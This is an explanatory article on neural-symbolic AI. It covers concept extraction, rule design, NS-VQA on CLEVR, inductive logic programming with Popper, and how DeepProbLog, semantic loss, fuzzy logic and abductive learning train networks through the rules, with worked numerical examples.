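# Neural-symbolic systems: combining neural perception with symbolic reasoning, and what they cost to train

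## What a neural-symbolic system is

A neural-symbolic system uses a neural network to turn raw input, such as an image, into symbols, then reasons over those symbols with explicit rules or programs. Researchers also spell the term "neuro-symbolic" or "neurosymbolic". The combination is appealing because networks handle messy data well and rules give answers that a person can check. But the network has to learn what each symbol stands for, which usually takes labels, heavy training or both.

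The standard small example of a neural-symbolic system adds two handwritten digits. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019) uses it to introduce DeepProbLog, a logic programming language that can call neural networks. The input is a pair of images, say a 3 and a 5. A network takes each image separately and assigns a probability to each of the ten digits. A person writes the rule that defines the answer as the sum of the two numbers. Each pair of training images is labelled only with its sum, here 8, and not with the individual digits. Nine ordered pairs of digits add up to 8 (0 and 8, 1 and 7, and so on), so one example teaches the network little. But few ways of reading the images match the sums across thousands of examples.

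An ordinary network could learn the same task directly by choosing among the nineteen possible sums, from 0 to 18. It would have no way to use the definition of addition, and it would work only for sums of two digits. The digit reader inside DeepProbLog can work in other tasks that involve digits, and it handles multi-digit numbers without further training.

*DeepProofLog* (2025) uses the same example with longer numbers, adding them column by column and carrying. The images come from MNIST, a public collection with 60,000 training images, and each image is used in only one sum. That gives 30,000 training sums for one-digit numbers but only 3,000 for ten-digit numbers, so longer sums mean fewer labels, and each label covers more digits.

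### What each half does, and what it lacks

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. To train it, a program runs a batch of examples through the network and uses a "loss function" to measure how far the outputs are from the right ones. The program then computes which change to each parameter would reduce the loss, and moves each parameter slightly that way. After many rounds, the network gives good outputs for inputs like those in the training data. A network that recognizes digits stores what it has learned about the shape of a 3 in its parameters, without anyone having written a description of it. Every step between the parameters and the loss must be differentiable, which means roughly that a small change in a parameter must produce a smooth, computable change in the result. This requirement causes much of the trouble in neural-symbolic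 work, because a rule that is simply true or false doesn't meet it.

A symbolic reasoner derives conclusions from facts and rules. Manhaeve and colleagues illustrate this with a textbook program about a burglar alarm. The alarm goes off if there is a burglary or an earthquake, and a neighbour calls if the alarm goes off and the neighbour hears it. Given a burglary and a neighbour, Mary, who hears the alarm, the reasoner derives that Mary calls, and it can list the steps. It needs no examples to do this, and the same rules apply to any neighbour the programmer adds later.

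Logic alone handles real-world problems poorly. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, give three reasons: complete knowledge is almost never available, few statements hold without exception, and logic has no good way to use sensory data. To illustrate the third, they point out that even a black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels has 2^256 possible patterns, and that nobody can write rules that pick out the ones that look like a 4.

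Their list of complaints about neural networks is longer. Networks need a lot of data, offer no easy way to add expert knowledge, are opaque, can produce outputs that violate a constraint, and perform worse on data unlike their training data. Belle and Marcus also say they are weak at structured reasoning. This complaint is now the most dated. The study they cite for it is from 2018, and even *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026), which argues for neural-symbolic designs, acknowledges rapid advances in the reasoning of large language models. The complaints about data, opacity and constraint violations are now stronger reasons to use neural-symbolic systems.

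### The vocabulary

In a driving task from *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), the system receives an image from a dashboard camera and must decide whether the car may go on. The rules require the car to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light.

A *concept* is a symbol with an intended meaning that the network must infer from the input. Here "pedestrian", "red light" and "green light" are concepts, each true or false of a given image; in the addition task, the concepts are the two digits. The *concept extractor* is the neural network that assigns a probability to each concept, given the input. The *rules* are the explicit knowledge that links concepts to answers, and the *reasoner* applies the rules to the concepts and returns an answer. Marconato and colleagues call the rules "prior knowledge" and the reasoner the "inference layer". The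 reasoner can be something other than a logic engine; for example, *A-NeSI* (2022), which approximates the reasoning step when exact computation is too slow, works with any function that returns exactly one answer for each combination of concept values.

*Grounding* is the link between a symbol and what it is meant to stand for in the input. The grounding of "red light" is correct if the concept extractor's "red light" output rises when, and only when, the image contains a red light. Training has to bring this about, because using the name "red light" in the rules does not.

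Three kinds of label can help train a neural-symbolic system. An *answer label* gives only the final answer, such as "8" or "stop". A *concept label* gives the true value of a concept, such as "the left digit is a 3" or "this image contains a pedestrian". In systems that answer questions in ordinary language, a *program label* gives the question as a formal program that a reasoner can run. For "How many red cubes are there?", the program would select the cubes, keep the red ones and count them. Training on answer labels is a form of *weak supervision*, because these labels constrain the concepts without stating them.

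### A short history

From the mid-1950s to the mid-1990s, symbolic methods dominated AI research. One of the first AI programs, the Logic Theorist of 1955–56, proved 38 theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s used rules that engineers wrote by hand from specialists' knowledge. MYCIN, a program for diagnosing blood infections, had about 450 rules and did as well as some experts and considerably better than junior doctors. But extracting knowledge from experts by hand was slow, large rule bases were hard to maintain, and the systems broke down on cases just outside their domain.

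Several groups tried to combine rules with learning in the 1990s. Towell and Shavlik's KBANN (1994) inserted logical rules into a neural network, trained the network and then extracted rules from it. Garcez and Zaverucha's CILP (1999) combined logic programming with backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing how each parameter affects the loss. Most AI researchers had a low opinion of neural networks until around 2012, when training on graphics processors made networks far more powerful.

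Work picked up again in the mid-2010s, once networks could recognise images and speech dependably enough to make connecting them to logic worthwhile. *DeepProbLog* (2018), a typical paper from this revival, introduced the language used in the digit example. The language extends ProbLog, an existing language in which facts carry probabilities, mainly by letting a neural network supply some of those probabilities. ProbLog's reasoning methods could stay largely unchanged. The field has had its own journal since 2023.

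### Kautz's types and the dispute over scope

In 2022 the computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted the possible combinations into six types, which Mättas, Järv and Tammet restate in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*. In the first, a network takes in symbols and produces symbols, as in machine translation. In the second, a symbolic program calls a network as a subroutine, as a game-playing program does to rate positions. The third is a cascade, in which a reasoner takes the symbols a network produces as its input. In the fourth, rules are used in training the network. In the fifth, the network has to predict within a fixed symbolic scheme, and in the sixth, its architecture contains reasoning steps. The types are not sharply separated. The survey places DeepProbLog in the second, although the digit example looks just as much like the third. From here on, "neural-symbolic system"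 covers the second and third types, as well as systems that use symbolic knowledge in training a network, since that knowledge can replace labels.

Researchers disagree more about where the field ends. Chiatti and colleagues take the broad view, in which the symbolic part can be any computer program, including one that a language model calls as a tool. Kautz's research page at the University of Virginia, *Neurosymbolic Reasoning*, describes the subject as giving large language models the ability to use formal reasoning tools. TU Wien's tutorial *Neurosymbolic AI* states the principle as "let the LLM propose, let the solver check". A solver is a program that searches for values satisfying a set of constraints. Belle and Marcus count the code interpreters inside today's language-model products as neural-symbolic, but they acknowledge in a footnote that it is debatable whether a Python interpreter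 counts in the same way as a solver for logical formulas.

On the strict side, De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining neurosymbolic AI*, observe that the field has no generally accepted formal definition and propose one. A neural-symbolic model, for them, pairs a logic with a "belief function", usually a neural network that weights each possible state of affairs. Inference multiplies the two and adds up the results. When the number of possible states is finite, this comes to

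F(φ) = Σ l(φ, ω) × b(φ, ω), summed over all states ω,

where φ is a logical formula, l is 1 if the state satisfies the formula and 0 if it does not, and b is the network's weight for that state. In their example a network processes a camera image from a mathematics department and outputs probabilities for "happy", "coffee" and "publication", and the formula states that happiness requires a coffee or a publication. Three true-or-false symbols give eight states. Only one of them breaks the formula (happy, with neither), so F adds up the probabilities of the other seven. De Smet and De Raedt fit 26 existing systems into this scheme, with fuzzy truth values in place of 0 and 1 for some of them. It is a definition of inference only and leaves open how a system learns.

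Mättas and colleagues draw the line less formally. They require an explicit symbolic representation with defined semantics, and operations on it that constrain, check or otherwise take part in training or inference. They class looking up documents or calling a tool as "adjacent context". A language model that writes a database query does qualify if a query engine then executes it, and by that wording a model that writes a Python program for an interpreter to run seems to qualify too. The strict and broad definitions are therefore closer than they appear, and some of the same people are behind both. De Smet and De Raedt take their strict definition from Garcez and Lamb, who both signed the broad one.

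The choice of definition still affects what counts as evidence for neural-symbolic AI. Under the broad definition, the success of any language model with a code interpreter counts. But the strict definition is more useful for studying how a network learns concepts from answer labels, or how much computation it takes to run a reasoner inside the training loop, because a language model can call a calculator without doing either.

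### What advocates claim

Advocates of these systems promise valid reasoning, reusable parts, less need for data and steps that a person can inspect. Support for these promises is uneven, so Mättas and colleagues label each one in their survey by whether the original paper measured it, proved it under stated assumptions or only asserted it.

Valid reasoning, which Chiatti and colleagues call a key advantage, means that correct concepts and correct rules yield a correct answer. If the concept extractor mistakes a 4 for a 9, the reasoner will add correctly but get the wrong sum. Some designs do not guarantee valid reasoning. Belle and Marcus warn that if the rules serve only as a penalty during training, the finished network may still break them.

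The claim that learned concepts can be reused rests on modularity. Marconato and colleagues describe the hope that concepts learned in one task will work in new situations with little loss of performance, as the digit reader's do when it moves from single digits to long numbers. They stress that this depends on the concepts being grounded correctly, and good answers on the original task do not establish that they are.

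Chiatti and colleagues report that systems with built-in knowledge can learn from substantially less data than purely neural baselines. This is plausible for addition, where the network is given the rule and does not have to learn arithmetic. A fair comparison would also count the work of writing the rules and the computation that the reasoner adds to training. It would need a strong baseline too, because a network already trained on broad data may need few new examples with or without rules.

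Neural-symbolic systems are said to be inspectable because one can trace a decision back through the rules to well-defined concepts. For example, a car stopped because "red light" was true. This tracing covers only the symbolic half of the system. The step from pixels to "red light" happens inside a neural network and is as opaque as in any other, so the explanation is only as good as how accurately the network recognizes red lights.

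## Dividing a task into perception, symbols and rules

The designer of a neural-symbolic system first has to choose which objects, attributes and relations get a symbol, and which parts of the task to leave to the network and which to the rules. In the driving task, the network could output only "pedestrian" and "red light", and one short rule would determine whether to stop. It could instead output the position of every traffic light and lane marking, with longer rules to determine which light applies to the car. It could also output "stop" directly, which would leave nothing for the rules to do. Leaving more of the task to the rules lets a person inspect more of the decision, but the network usually has to identify more concepts correctly.

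### CLEVR, a world with a fixed vocabulary

NS-VQA, a system from 2018, shows the division clearly, partly because the dataset it was tested on, CLEVR, came with a ready-made vocabulary. *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) has 100,000 synthetic images, each showing three to ten simple solids. Each solid is a cube, sphere or cylinder, small or large, metal or rubber, and one of eight colours. These fifteen attribute values describe 96 kinds of object. An object can also be to the left or right of another, in front of it or behind it, or share an attribute with it, such as size.

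Johnson and colleagues generated about a million questions about the images from 90 families of templates. Each question comes with a formal program that gives the right answer when run on the true list of objects. They wanted a test on which systems could not do well by guessing. In older collections of questions about photographs, a system could answer "What covers the ground?" with "snow" and often be right, because people tended to ask it about snowy scenes. CLEVR's generator balances the answers within each family and discards questions without a clear answer, such as one about "the cube" in a scene with several cubes.

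In CLEVR, one object is "behind" another if it lies further along the camera's line of sight, projected onto the ground. Johnson and colleagues chose this geometric definition because everyday use of the word depends on viewpoint and context, and they found it hard to generate questions that matched that use. The definition suits a rule-based system because a short formula reproduces it exactly, but no such formula exists for what people mean by the word. Johnson and colleagues warned that a hand-crafted system with explicit knowledge of CLEVR's world might do well there and still not generalize to real settings.

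### NS-VQA, step by step

*Neural-Symbolic VQA* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2018) splits visual question answering (VQA) among three components. The *scene parser* turns the image into a table of objects. One network outlines each object and classifies its colour, material, size and shape, and the parser drops any outline with a confidence score below 0.9. A second network estimates each object's position in three dimensions from the outlined object and the whole image. The *question parser*, a network that maps one sequence of words to another, converts the question into a program. The *program executor*, a set of ordinary Python functions, runs that program on the table and has no access to the image.

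One of their worked examples has six objects:

| Object | Size | Shape | Material | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | large | sphere | rubber | gray |
| 2 | small | cube | metal | gray |
| 3 | large | cylinder | rubber | gray |
| 4 | large | sphere | metal | red |
| 5 | small | sphere | metal | red |
| 6 | small | cube | rubber | yellow |

The full table also has coordinates. The question concerns a gray ball of the same size as the cylinder, and asks what the ball is made of. The question parser writes an eight-step program:

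| Module | Effect | Output |
|---|---|---|
| `scene` | takes every object | list: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| `filter_shape[cylinder]` | keeps the cylinders | list: 3 |
| `unique` | takes the only object out of its list | object 3 |
| `same_size` | finds the other objects of that size | list: 1, 4 |
| `filter_color[gray]` | keeps the gray ones | list: 1 |
| `filter_shape[sphere]` | keeps the spheres | list: 1 |
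| `unique` | takes the only object out of its list | object 1 |
| `query_material` | looks up the material | rubber |

Because every intermediate output is visible, one can trace the effect of a perception error. If the scene parser recorded the cylinder as small, `same_size` would return objects 2, 5 and 6, the colour filter would leave only object 2, a cube, and the shape filter would leave nothing. The second `unique` would have no object to return, so the failure would be detectable. But if the parser mistook object 1's rubber for metal, all eight steps would run normally and the answer would be "metal". A wrong colour for the yellow cube would not change the answer.

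NS-VQA answered 99.8% of CLEVR's questions correctly after training that included 270 program labels, while people scored 92.6%. MAC, a purely neural network from the same year, reached 98.9%, so the score is a weak argument for the symbolic design, and the readable trace is a stronger one. The score also depends on built-in knowledge of the kind Johnson and colleagues had warned about, because Yi and colleagues wrote the executor's functions to cover exactly the operations in the dataset's questions. For a second test, on scenes from the video game Minecraft, they had to design a new table that covered twelve kinds of object and recorded the direction each object faced. The programs also needed new operations, such as a filter for "animal" that keeps both wolves and pigs.

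### Why the modules fit together

Every function in the executor has fixed input and output types. NS-VQA uses five types: a single object, a list of objects, an attribute value, a number, and a Boolean (yes or no). A filter takes a list and returns a list, so any number of filters can be chained in any order. `count` turns a list into a number. `query_material` needs a single object, so `unique` comes before it. The executor has 40 functions, counting each filter value separately, and the question parser can chain them into programs that nobody wrote in advance.

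Some sequences of modules fail, although Yi and colleagues describe the modules as free to appear "in any length and order". If the parser left out the last `unique`, for example, `query_material` would receive a list where it needs an object. NS-VQA then raises an error flag and picks an answer at random from the possible outputs of the final module. There are only two materials, so about half of these failures would count as correct answers. In practical use it would be better to report the error.

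Type checks also miss programs that are well formed but wrong. If the parser writes "left" where the question has "right", every type still matches. Yi and colleagues show a milder case. For a question about the colour of the thing in front of the brown object, the parser added a useless step that intersected the result with the list of all objects. The program still gave the correct answer, cyan.

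Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu (2025), in *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts*, apply the same typing to robots. "Orange" takes one object, while "left of" and the action "put left of" each take two. The action also has a precondition (the robot is holding the first object) and a postcondition (the first object is left of the second). The relation "left of", which helps answer questions about a picture, therefore also defines when the action has succeeded.

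### Moving the boundary

Either a rule or a network can handle a relation such as "left of". NS-VQA uses a network to estimate objects' coordinates and a rule to find the objects to the left. Mao and colleagues train a network to classify pairs of objects by whether one is left of the other. The rule needs no training and is exact wherever its definition is exact. A learned relation can match how people use the word, but it adds another concept that the network can ground incorrectly.

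The same choice comes up in video surveillance. Programs that learn event rules from the CAVIAR video benchmark start with a relation "close", computed by applying a hand-picked threshold to the distance between two people. *XLOG* (2026), which presents a reasoning engine for graphics processors, replaces the threshold with a small network that learns "close" from the coordinates. The network gets no distance labels and learns only from the training signal passed back through the event rules. Training therefore covers one more step between the pixels and the rules, though a separate tracker still has to supply the coordinates.

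In *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks*, Sinha, Premsri and colleagues (2026) compared three programming frameworks, DeepProbLog, Scallop and DomiKnowS. They observe that current frameworks often ignore how raw data is given structure, so programmers have to improvise this step during preprocessing. Chiatti and colleagues describe a similar problem in industry, where engineers build and tune each module separately and join them with brittle "glue code". Errors then spread from one module to the next, and nobody can guarantee how the whole system will behave.

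### Where the rules come from

The most direct way to get rules is to have someone who knows the subject write them. This works well for addition, where the rule is short and never changes. For larger subjects, writing rules by hand is slow, and this held back expert systems. Sinha and colleagues add that every new task needs its own symbols and rules.

An existing knowledge graph can save some of that work. It stores facts as labelled links between things, such as a drug and a gene, and usually comes with an ontology, which defines the types of thing and the constraints on them. A graph holds many more facts than rules, but a program can look for rules in it. Chiatti and colleagues describe how one such program, AnyBURL, can suggest new uses for a drug by finding patterns that link drugs, genes and symptoms. *HyDI* (2026) combines a deep network with learned logical rules and applies them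 to ChEBI, an ontology of chemical compounds.

The third source is *inductive logic programming*, which learns rules from examples. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) illustrates it with four people, of whom only Alice is happy. Alice and Bob build Lego for a living, and Alice and Claire enjoy Lego. Dave does neither. The learner concludes that anyone who builds Lego for a living and enjoys it is happy, although four people are too few to make the rule reliable. It needs background knowledge (the jobs and tastes), positive examples (Alice), negative examples (the other three) and limits on the form of the rules, because otherwise there are infinitely many candidates.

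These rules can also be programs, so the field overlaps with *program synthesis*, the automatic construction of programs from examples or specifications. Cropper and Dumančić show how a learner could arrive at quicksort, a standard sorting algorithm, from two correctly sorted lists and two incorrectly sorted ones. However, the learner also starts with background knowledge that contains much of the algorithm, including an operation that splits a list into smaller and larger elements. Choosing such operations also takes expertise. In *Think-Verify-Revise* (2026), a more recent approach, a vision-language model drafts the rules and a logic network checks them.

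### Learning a rule by elimination

Cropper and Morel (2020), in *Learning programs by learning from failures*, introduced Popper, a rule learner named after the philosopher Karl Popper because it works by refuting candidate programs. In their example, it has to learn to find the last element of a list. The positive examples state that the last letter of "laura" is *a* and that of "penelope" is *e*. The negative examples rule out *m* for "emma" and *e* for "james". The background knowledge provides operations for taking the first element of a list, removing it, reversing the list, and testing whether the list is empty. The example is limited to eight candidate programs to keep it small.

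1. Popper generates the candidate "the last element is the first element" and tests it. It gives *l* and *p*, so it misses both positive examples and is too specific. An extra condition can only make a rule apply less often, so Popper also deletes the two candidates that add conditions to this one.
2. The next candidate is "the last element is the second element". It gives *a* for "laura" and *e* for "penelope", both correct by coincidence. But it gives *m* for "emma", which a negative example forbids, so it is too general. An alternative rule can only make a program accept more, so Popper deletes the two candidates that combine this rule with another.
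3. Two candidates remain. Popper tries "reverse the list and take the first element", which fits all four examples, and returns it.

Without the "emma" example, Popper would have stopped at the second step with a wrong rule. Inductive logic programming can often learn from very few examples, sometimes one, but they have to be the right ones, and a near miss like "emma" helps more than many easy cases. A later version, described in *Symmetry breaking for inductive logic programming* (2025), also saves any program that covers at least one positive example and no negative ones, then looks for the smallest combination of these programs that covers all the positive examples.

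Realistic searches are far larger. Cropper, Gouveia and Cerna (2025), in *Honey, I Shrunk the Hypothesis Space (Through Logical Preprocessing)*, consider eight simple relations, such as "odd", "even" and "tail", with at most four conditions or conclusions and four variables per rule. This gives at least 3,183,545 possible rules, and any set of them is a candidate program. They reduce this number by analyzing the background knowledge before looking at any examples. If no number in it is both odd and even, the learner can skip every rule that requires both. In the best cases, ten seconds of this preprocessing cut learning time from over ten hours to two seconds, without loss of accuracy.

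Popper received its words as lists of letters, and most rule learners also need symbols as input. Gao, Soldà and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* that earlier methods for learning rules from images relied on labels for the objects in them. Their system, γILP, groups similar images into clusters and learns rules over the clusters. Where no relation between objects is given, it puts a placeholder in the rule. It then retrieves the images that the rule's variables stand for, and a language model proposes a name for the placeholder. This removes the need for labels, but someone still has to check that the name fits.

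### Design errors

If the designer leaves out a concept, no rule can recover it. Suppose two CLEVR scenes differ only in that one cylinder has a crack. The vocabulary has no word for cracks, so both scenes produce the same table and the executor must return the same answer. *Interpretable Prognostics with Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), a study of predicting how long machines will last, calls a set of concepts *complete* if it is enough to predict the target accurately. It treats the sets available in industry as incomplete, because engineers do not know every way a complex machine can wear out.

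The models in that study still predicted well from a very incomplete set. They were variants of the *concept bottleneck model*, a network that predicts concepts first and then computes its answer from them, but these variants also used extra information alongside the concepts. Extra information can also pass through the concepts themselves. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) describes a small network trained with one of three concepts missing. When training put little weight on the concept labels, the network seemed to pass additional information through the other two concepts. The answers can then be good even though the concept values no longer mean what their names suggest. NS-VQA's table of discrete values mostly prevents this, so a missing concept is more likely to cause wrong answers, which are at least easier to notice.

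A vocabulary can also be so fine-grained that labelling becomes impractical. The object detector in NS-VQA had a separate class for each combination of shape, material and colour, such as "blue rubber cube", so thirteen attribute values produced 48 classes. This was practical because the program that rendered the images also labelled them. Another attribute with ten values would have raised the number of classes to 480, whereas representing each attribute separately would have added only ten symbols.

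Larger vocabularies also bring diminishing returns. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), going from 500 to 2,000 concepts substantially improved accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but the remaining 2,751 added little. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a pool of concepts found without labels and repeatedly adds the one that best explains the system's current mistakes. On eight datasets, it used fewer concepts than other label-free methods and stayed close to the accuracy of an unrestricted network. A person still has to work out what each of these concepts means before writing a rule with it.

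Some concepts cannot be labeled from the input. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) lists concepts that language models proposed for recognizing birds in photographs, including "loud, rasping voice" and "a Mohs hardness of 10", which is the hardness of diamond.

Rules that ignore exceptions cause a different kind of failure. A car that always stops at a red light will also stop when a police officer waves it through, and nobody can write a rule for that exception if the vocabulary has no symbol for "police officer". Exceptions also cause problems for programs that learn rules from examples. The first version of Popper had to fit every example, so one exception or labelling mistake could make it reject a useful rule. The version that *HyDI* uses weighs the length of the rules against the number of errors, while *Explaining Weather Bulletins via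 ILP* (2026) describes a framework that attaches a penalty to each example. Both approaches can keep a mostly correct rule, but they can also treat a rare exception as noise, which is dangerous if that exception matters for safety.

### A welding inspector under construction

A Penn State University project announced in November 2026 applies this division of labour to factory work. According to Penn State's *Researchers building manufacturing AI that can explain reasoning to engineers*, students are training networks to spot cracks, porosity and other defects in welds at a Pennsylvania manufacturer, and building a knowledge graph from welding rules and standards. The defects are the concepts, and the links in the graph act as rules. For example, one link connects porosity to an electrode that travels too fast.

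The system does not yet trace a defect to its likely cause or suggest a new setting for a welder to check. Both are planned, as is a second case study on assembly lines at General Motors. Penn State has not reported any accuracy figures for the defect detection or the explanations. The researchers expect that success at one small and one large company would show that the approach works for companies of any size, but two sites are limited evidence for that. Porosity can come from the wrong voltage or from excessive speed, so the system will probably need symbols for the machine's settings as well as for the defects in the image to tell the two causes apart.

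## Training the network through the rules

After the designer chooses the concepts and writes the rules, the network must still learn to recognize the concepts. The training data often has labels only for the final answer, so the training method must turn an error in the answer into a correction for each concept. In the addition task, it must correct the predictions for two digits using only the label for their sum.

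### From the sum back to the digits

Let x stand for the input, c for one complete assignment of values to the concepts, and y for the answer. The network supplies p(c | x), the probability of each assignment, and the rules determine which assignments yield which answer. The probability of an answer is then

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x), summed over every c that yields y,

and the loss is −log p(y | x). This is the sum from De Smet and De Raedt's definition, with probabilities as the weights, and its usual name is *weighted model counting*. DeepProbLog is the best-known system that trains on it.

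Suppose the network gives image 1 a probability of 0.7 of being a 3 and 0.3 of being a 5, and image 2 a probability of 0.4 of being a 3 and 0.6 of being a 5. The label, the sum of the two digits, is 8. The network reads each image separately, so the probability of a pair is the product of two outputs. This gives 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 for "3 and 5" and 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 for "5 and 3". The seven other pairs that add up to 8, such as 2 and 6, have probability zero. The total probability of a sum of 8 is therefore 0.54, and the loss is −ln 0.54, or about 0.62. A network that was certain of a valid pair would have a loss of zero.

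The derivative of p(8) with respect to one output is the probability of the matching digit in the other image. Dividing it by −0.54 gives the derivative of the loss with respect to that output.

| Output | Current value | Derivative of p(8) | Derivative of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 is a 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | −1.11 |
| Image 1 is a 5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.74 |
| Image 2 is a 5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | −1.30 |
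| Image 2 is a 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.56 |

All four derivatives are negative, so raising any of these outputs would reduce the loss. The outputs cannot all rise, because the probabilities for one image must add up to 1. To ensure that they do, the network computes a raw score for each digit and converts the scores into probabilities in a final step, the softmax. The derivative of the loss with respect to a digit's raw score is the digit's current probability minus its probability given the label. Given that the sum is 8, the pair "3 and 5" has probability 0.42 / 0.54 = 0.78, and "5 and 3" has 0.22. The derivative is 0.70 − 0.78 = −0.08 for "3" in image 1 and 0.60 − 0.78 = −0.18 for "5" in image 2. A training step raises both scores, and it raises the second more because the network was less certain about image 2. A 9 cannot appear in any valid pair, so the step lowers its score in proportion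 to its current probability.

The rule has in effect turned the answer label into a soft label for each image, with 78% on one digit and 22% on the other. This soft label depends on what the network already outputs, so if the images show a 5 and a 3, in that order, the same step makes both readings worse. Any correction then has to come from other examples, which can help because a single network reads all the images. A sum of 0 or 18 has only one valid pair, so it determines both digits, and a sum of 1 leaves only two possibilities. Once the network can recognize a 0, it can also learn from a pair that contains a 0 and sums to 8, because the other digit must be an 8.

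The same reasoning works for rules other than addition. Manhaeve and colleagues write the derivative of the loss L with respect to a network parameter θ as

dL/dθ = dL/dP × Σ (dP/dpᵢ × dpᵢ/dθ),

where P is the probability of the answer and the pᵢ are the network's outputs. The last factor is ordinary backpropagation. The middle factor comes from the rules, which DeepProbLog converts into a circuit of additions and multiplications. In the burglar-alarm program, a burglary has probability 0.1, an earthquake 0.2, and Mary hears the alarm with probability 0.5. She then calls with probability 0.14. The derivative is 0.45 for the earthquake and 0.40 for the burglary. An earthquake only makes a difference if no burglary has already set off the alarm, hence 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The number of terms in the sum can grow exponentially with the number of concepts, which makes some of these circuits expensive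 to build.

Training through the rule helped most when labels were scarce. With 30,000 labelled sums, DeepProbLog got 97.2% of test sums right, against 93.5% for an ordinary network that chose among the nineteen possible sums. With 3,000 labelled sums, the scores were 92.2% and 78.3%. With 300, they were 67.2% and 23.6%, although DeepProbLog's score varied widely from run to run at that size.

Training can also adjust probabilities within the rules. Manhaeve and colleagues replaced some of the labels with random numbers and added a rule that a label is random with some unknown probability. With 80% of the labels random, the system with this rule got 73.2% of test sums right, against 46.4% without it and 8.8% for the ordinary network. It also estimated the share of random labels at 0.803.

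### Semantic loss: the same sum as a penalty

*A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) uses the same quantity as a penalty that a programmer can add to any network's loss. This penalty, called the *semantic loss*, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network's outputs satisfy a formula. In the worked case, the semantic loss for the formula "the two digits add up to 8" is again 0.62, with the same gradients. *On Improving Neurosymbolic Learning by Exploiting the Representation Space* (Naik, Tsamoura and colleagues, 2026) accordingly describes DeepProbLog and Scallop as minimizing semantic loss or approximations of it.

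The difference lies in where the answer comes from. In the version that Marconato and colleagues describe, the network outputs the digits and also predicts the sum directly. Its training loss is

ordinary loss on the predicted sum + μ × semantic loss,

where μ is a weight that the programmer chooses. If the direct output gives 8 a probability of 0.9, the ordinary loss is 0.11, and with μ = 1 the total is about 0.72. After training, the system takes its answer from the direct output, and the rule plays no further part.

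Xu and colleagues derived semantic loss from a short list of axioms and proved that no other function satisfies them all, apart from a constant factor. The axioms imply that two formulas with the same meaning have the same loss. They also imply that a formula stating a single fact, such as "image 1 is a 3", has the ordinary loss for a concept label, which is −ln 0.7 = 0.36 if the network gives that fact a probability of 0.7. The same calculation therefore works for both rules and concept labels.

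The formula can also be one that needs no labels. Xu and colleagues kept the labels on only 100 MNIST digits and applied the formula "each image shows exactly one digit" to the unlabelled ones. Accuracy rose from 78.5% to 98.4%. A standard penalty on uncertain outputs reached 96.3%, so most of the gain did not depend on logic. But that penalty has no obvious extension to complicated rules, whereas semantic loss applies to any formula over the outputs.

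### Fuzzy logic: degrees of truth in place of the sum

*Logic Tensor Networks* (2020) presents a framework of the same name that replaces true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. In its basic operators, "a and b" becomes a × b, "a or b" becomes a + b − ab, and "not a" becomes 1 − a. In the worked case, "3 and 5, or 5 and 3" has the value

0.42 + 0.12 − (0.42 × 0.12) = 0.4896,

or about 0.49. The loss is 1 minus this value, 0.51.

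The value falls short of 0.54 because the "or" operator subtracts an overlap between the two pairs, as if both could be true at once. This subtraction is correct for independent events such as a burglary and an earthquake, but image 1 cannot be both a 3 and a 5. The error here is small, and the gradients still point the right way. The error can be larger for other formulas. "Image 1 is a 3, or image 1 is a 3" has the fuzzy value 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.49 = 0.91, although the probability is still 0.7. Two equivalent ways of writing a rule can therefore train the network differently. When Xu and colleagues tried two fuzzy versions of "exactly one digit", the first always had the value 1 and the second stayed within 0.01 of it, so neither gave a usable training signal.

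For digit addition, Logic Tensor Networks uses a different operator, a generalized mean, to compute "there exist" in the formula "there exist two digits that match the images and add up to 8." It raises the value of each of the nine valid pairs to the power p, averages the results, and takes the p-th root. With p = 1, the worked case gives 0.54 / 9 = 0.06, which is proportional to the exact probability. With p = 6, it gives 0.29, and nearly all the gradient goes to the pair with the highest value, which is a matter of chance early in training. On two-digit numbers, training with p = 2 from the start gave poor results, and raising p gradually from 1 to 6 looked most promising.

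The network barely learns with some fuzzy operators. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020) warns about operators that pass a gradient to only one of their inputs, such as the Gödel operators, which compute "and" as the minimum and "or" as the maximum. With these operators, the worked case has the value 0.6, which is image 2's output for "5", so image 1 gets no gradient. The Łukasiewicz "and" is a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative. In an untrained network every digit has a probability of about 0.1, so every pair has the value 0 and training cannot begin.

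Products avoid both problems, but a long chain of "and" multiplies many numbers below 1, so the gradient can shrink towards zero. *logLTN* (2023) uses logarithms, which turn the products into sums.

### Abductive learning: a guess that serves as a label

Abduction is reasoning from an observation to a possible explanation. *Tunneling Neural Perception and Logic Reasoning through Abductive Learning* (2018) compared its task to deciphering Mayan hieroglyphs because the program started without the meanings of the symbols or the rules of calculation. In the more common setting, the rules are known, and *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (2025) describes two steps. The reasoner first lists every concept assignment compatible with the answer. The program then selects the one that best fits the network's current outputs and trains the network on it as if a person had supplied the concept labels.

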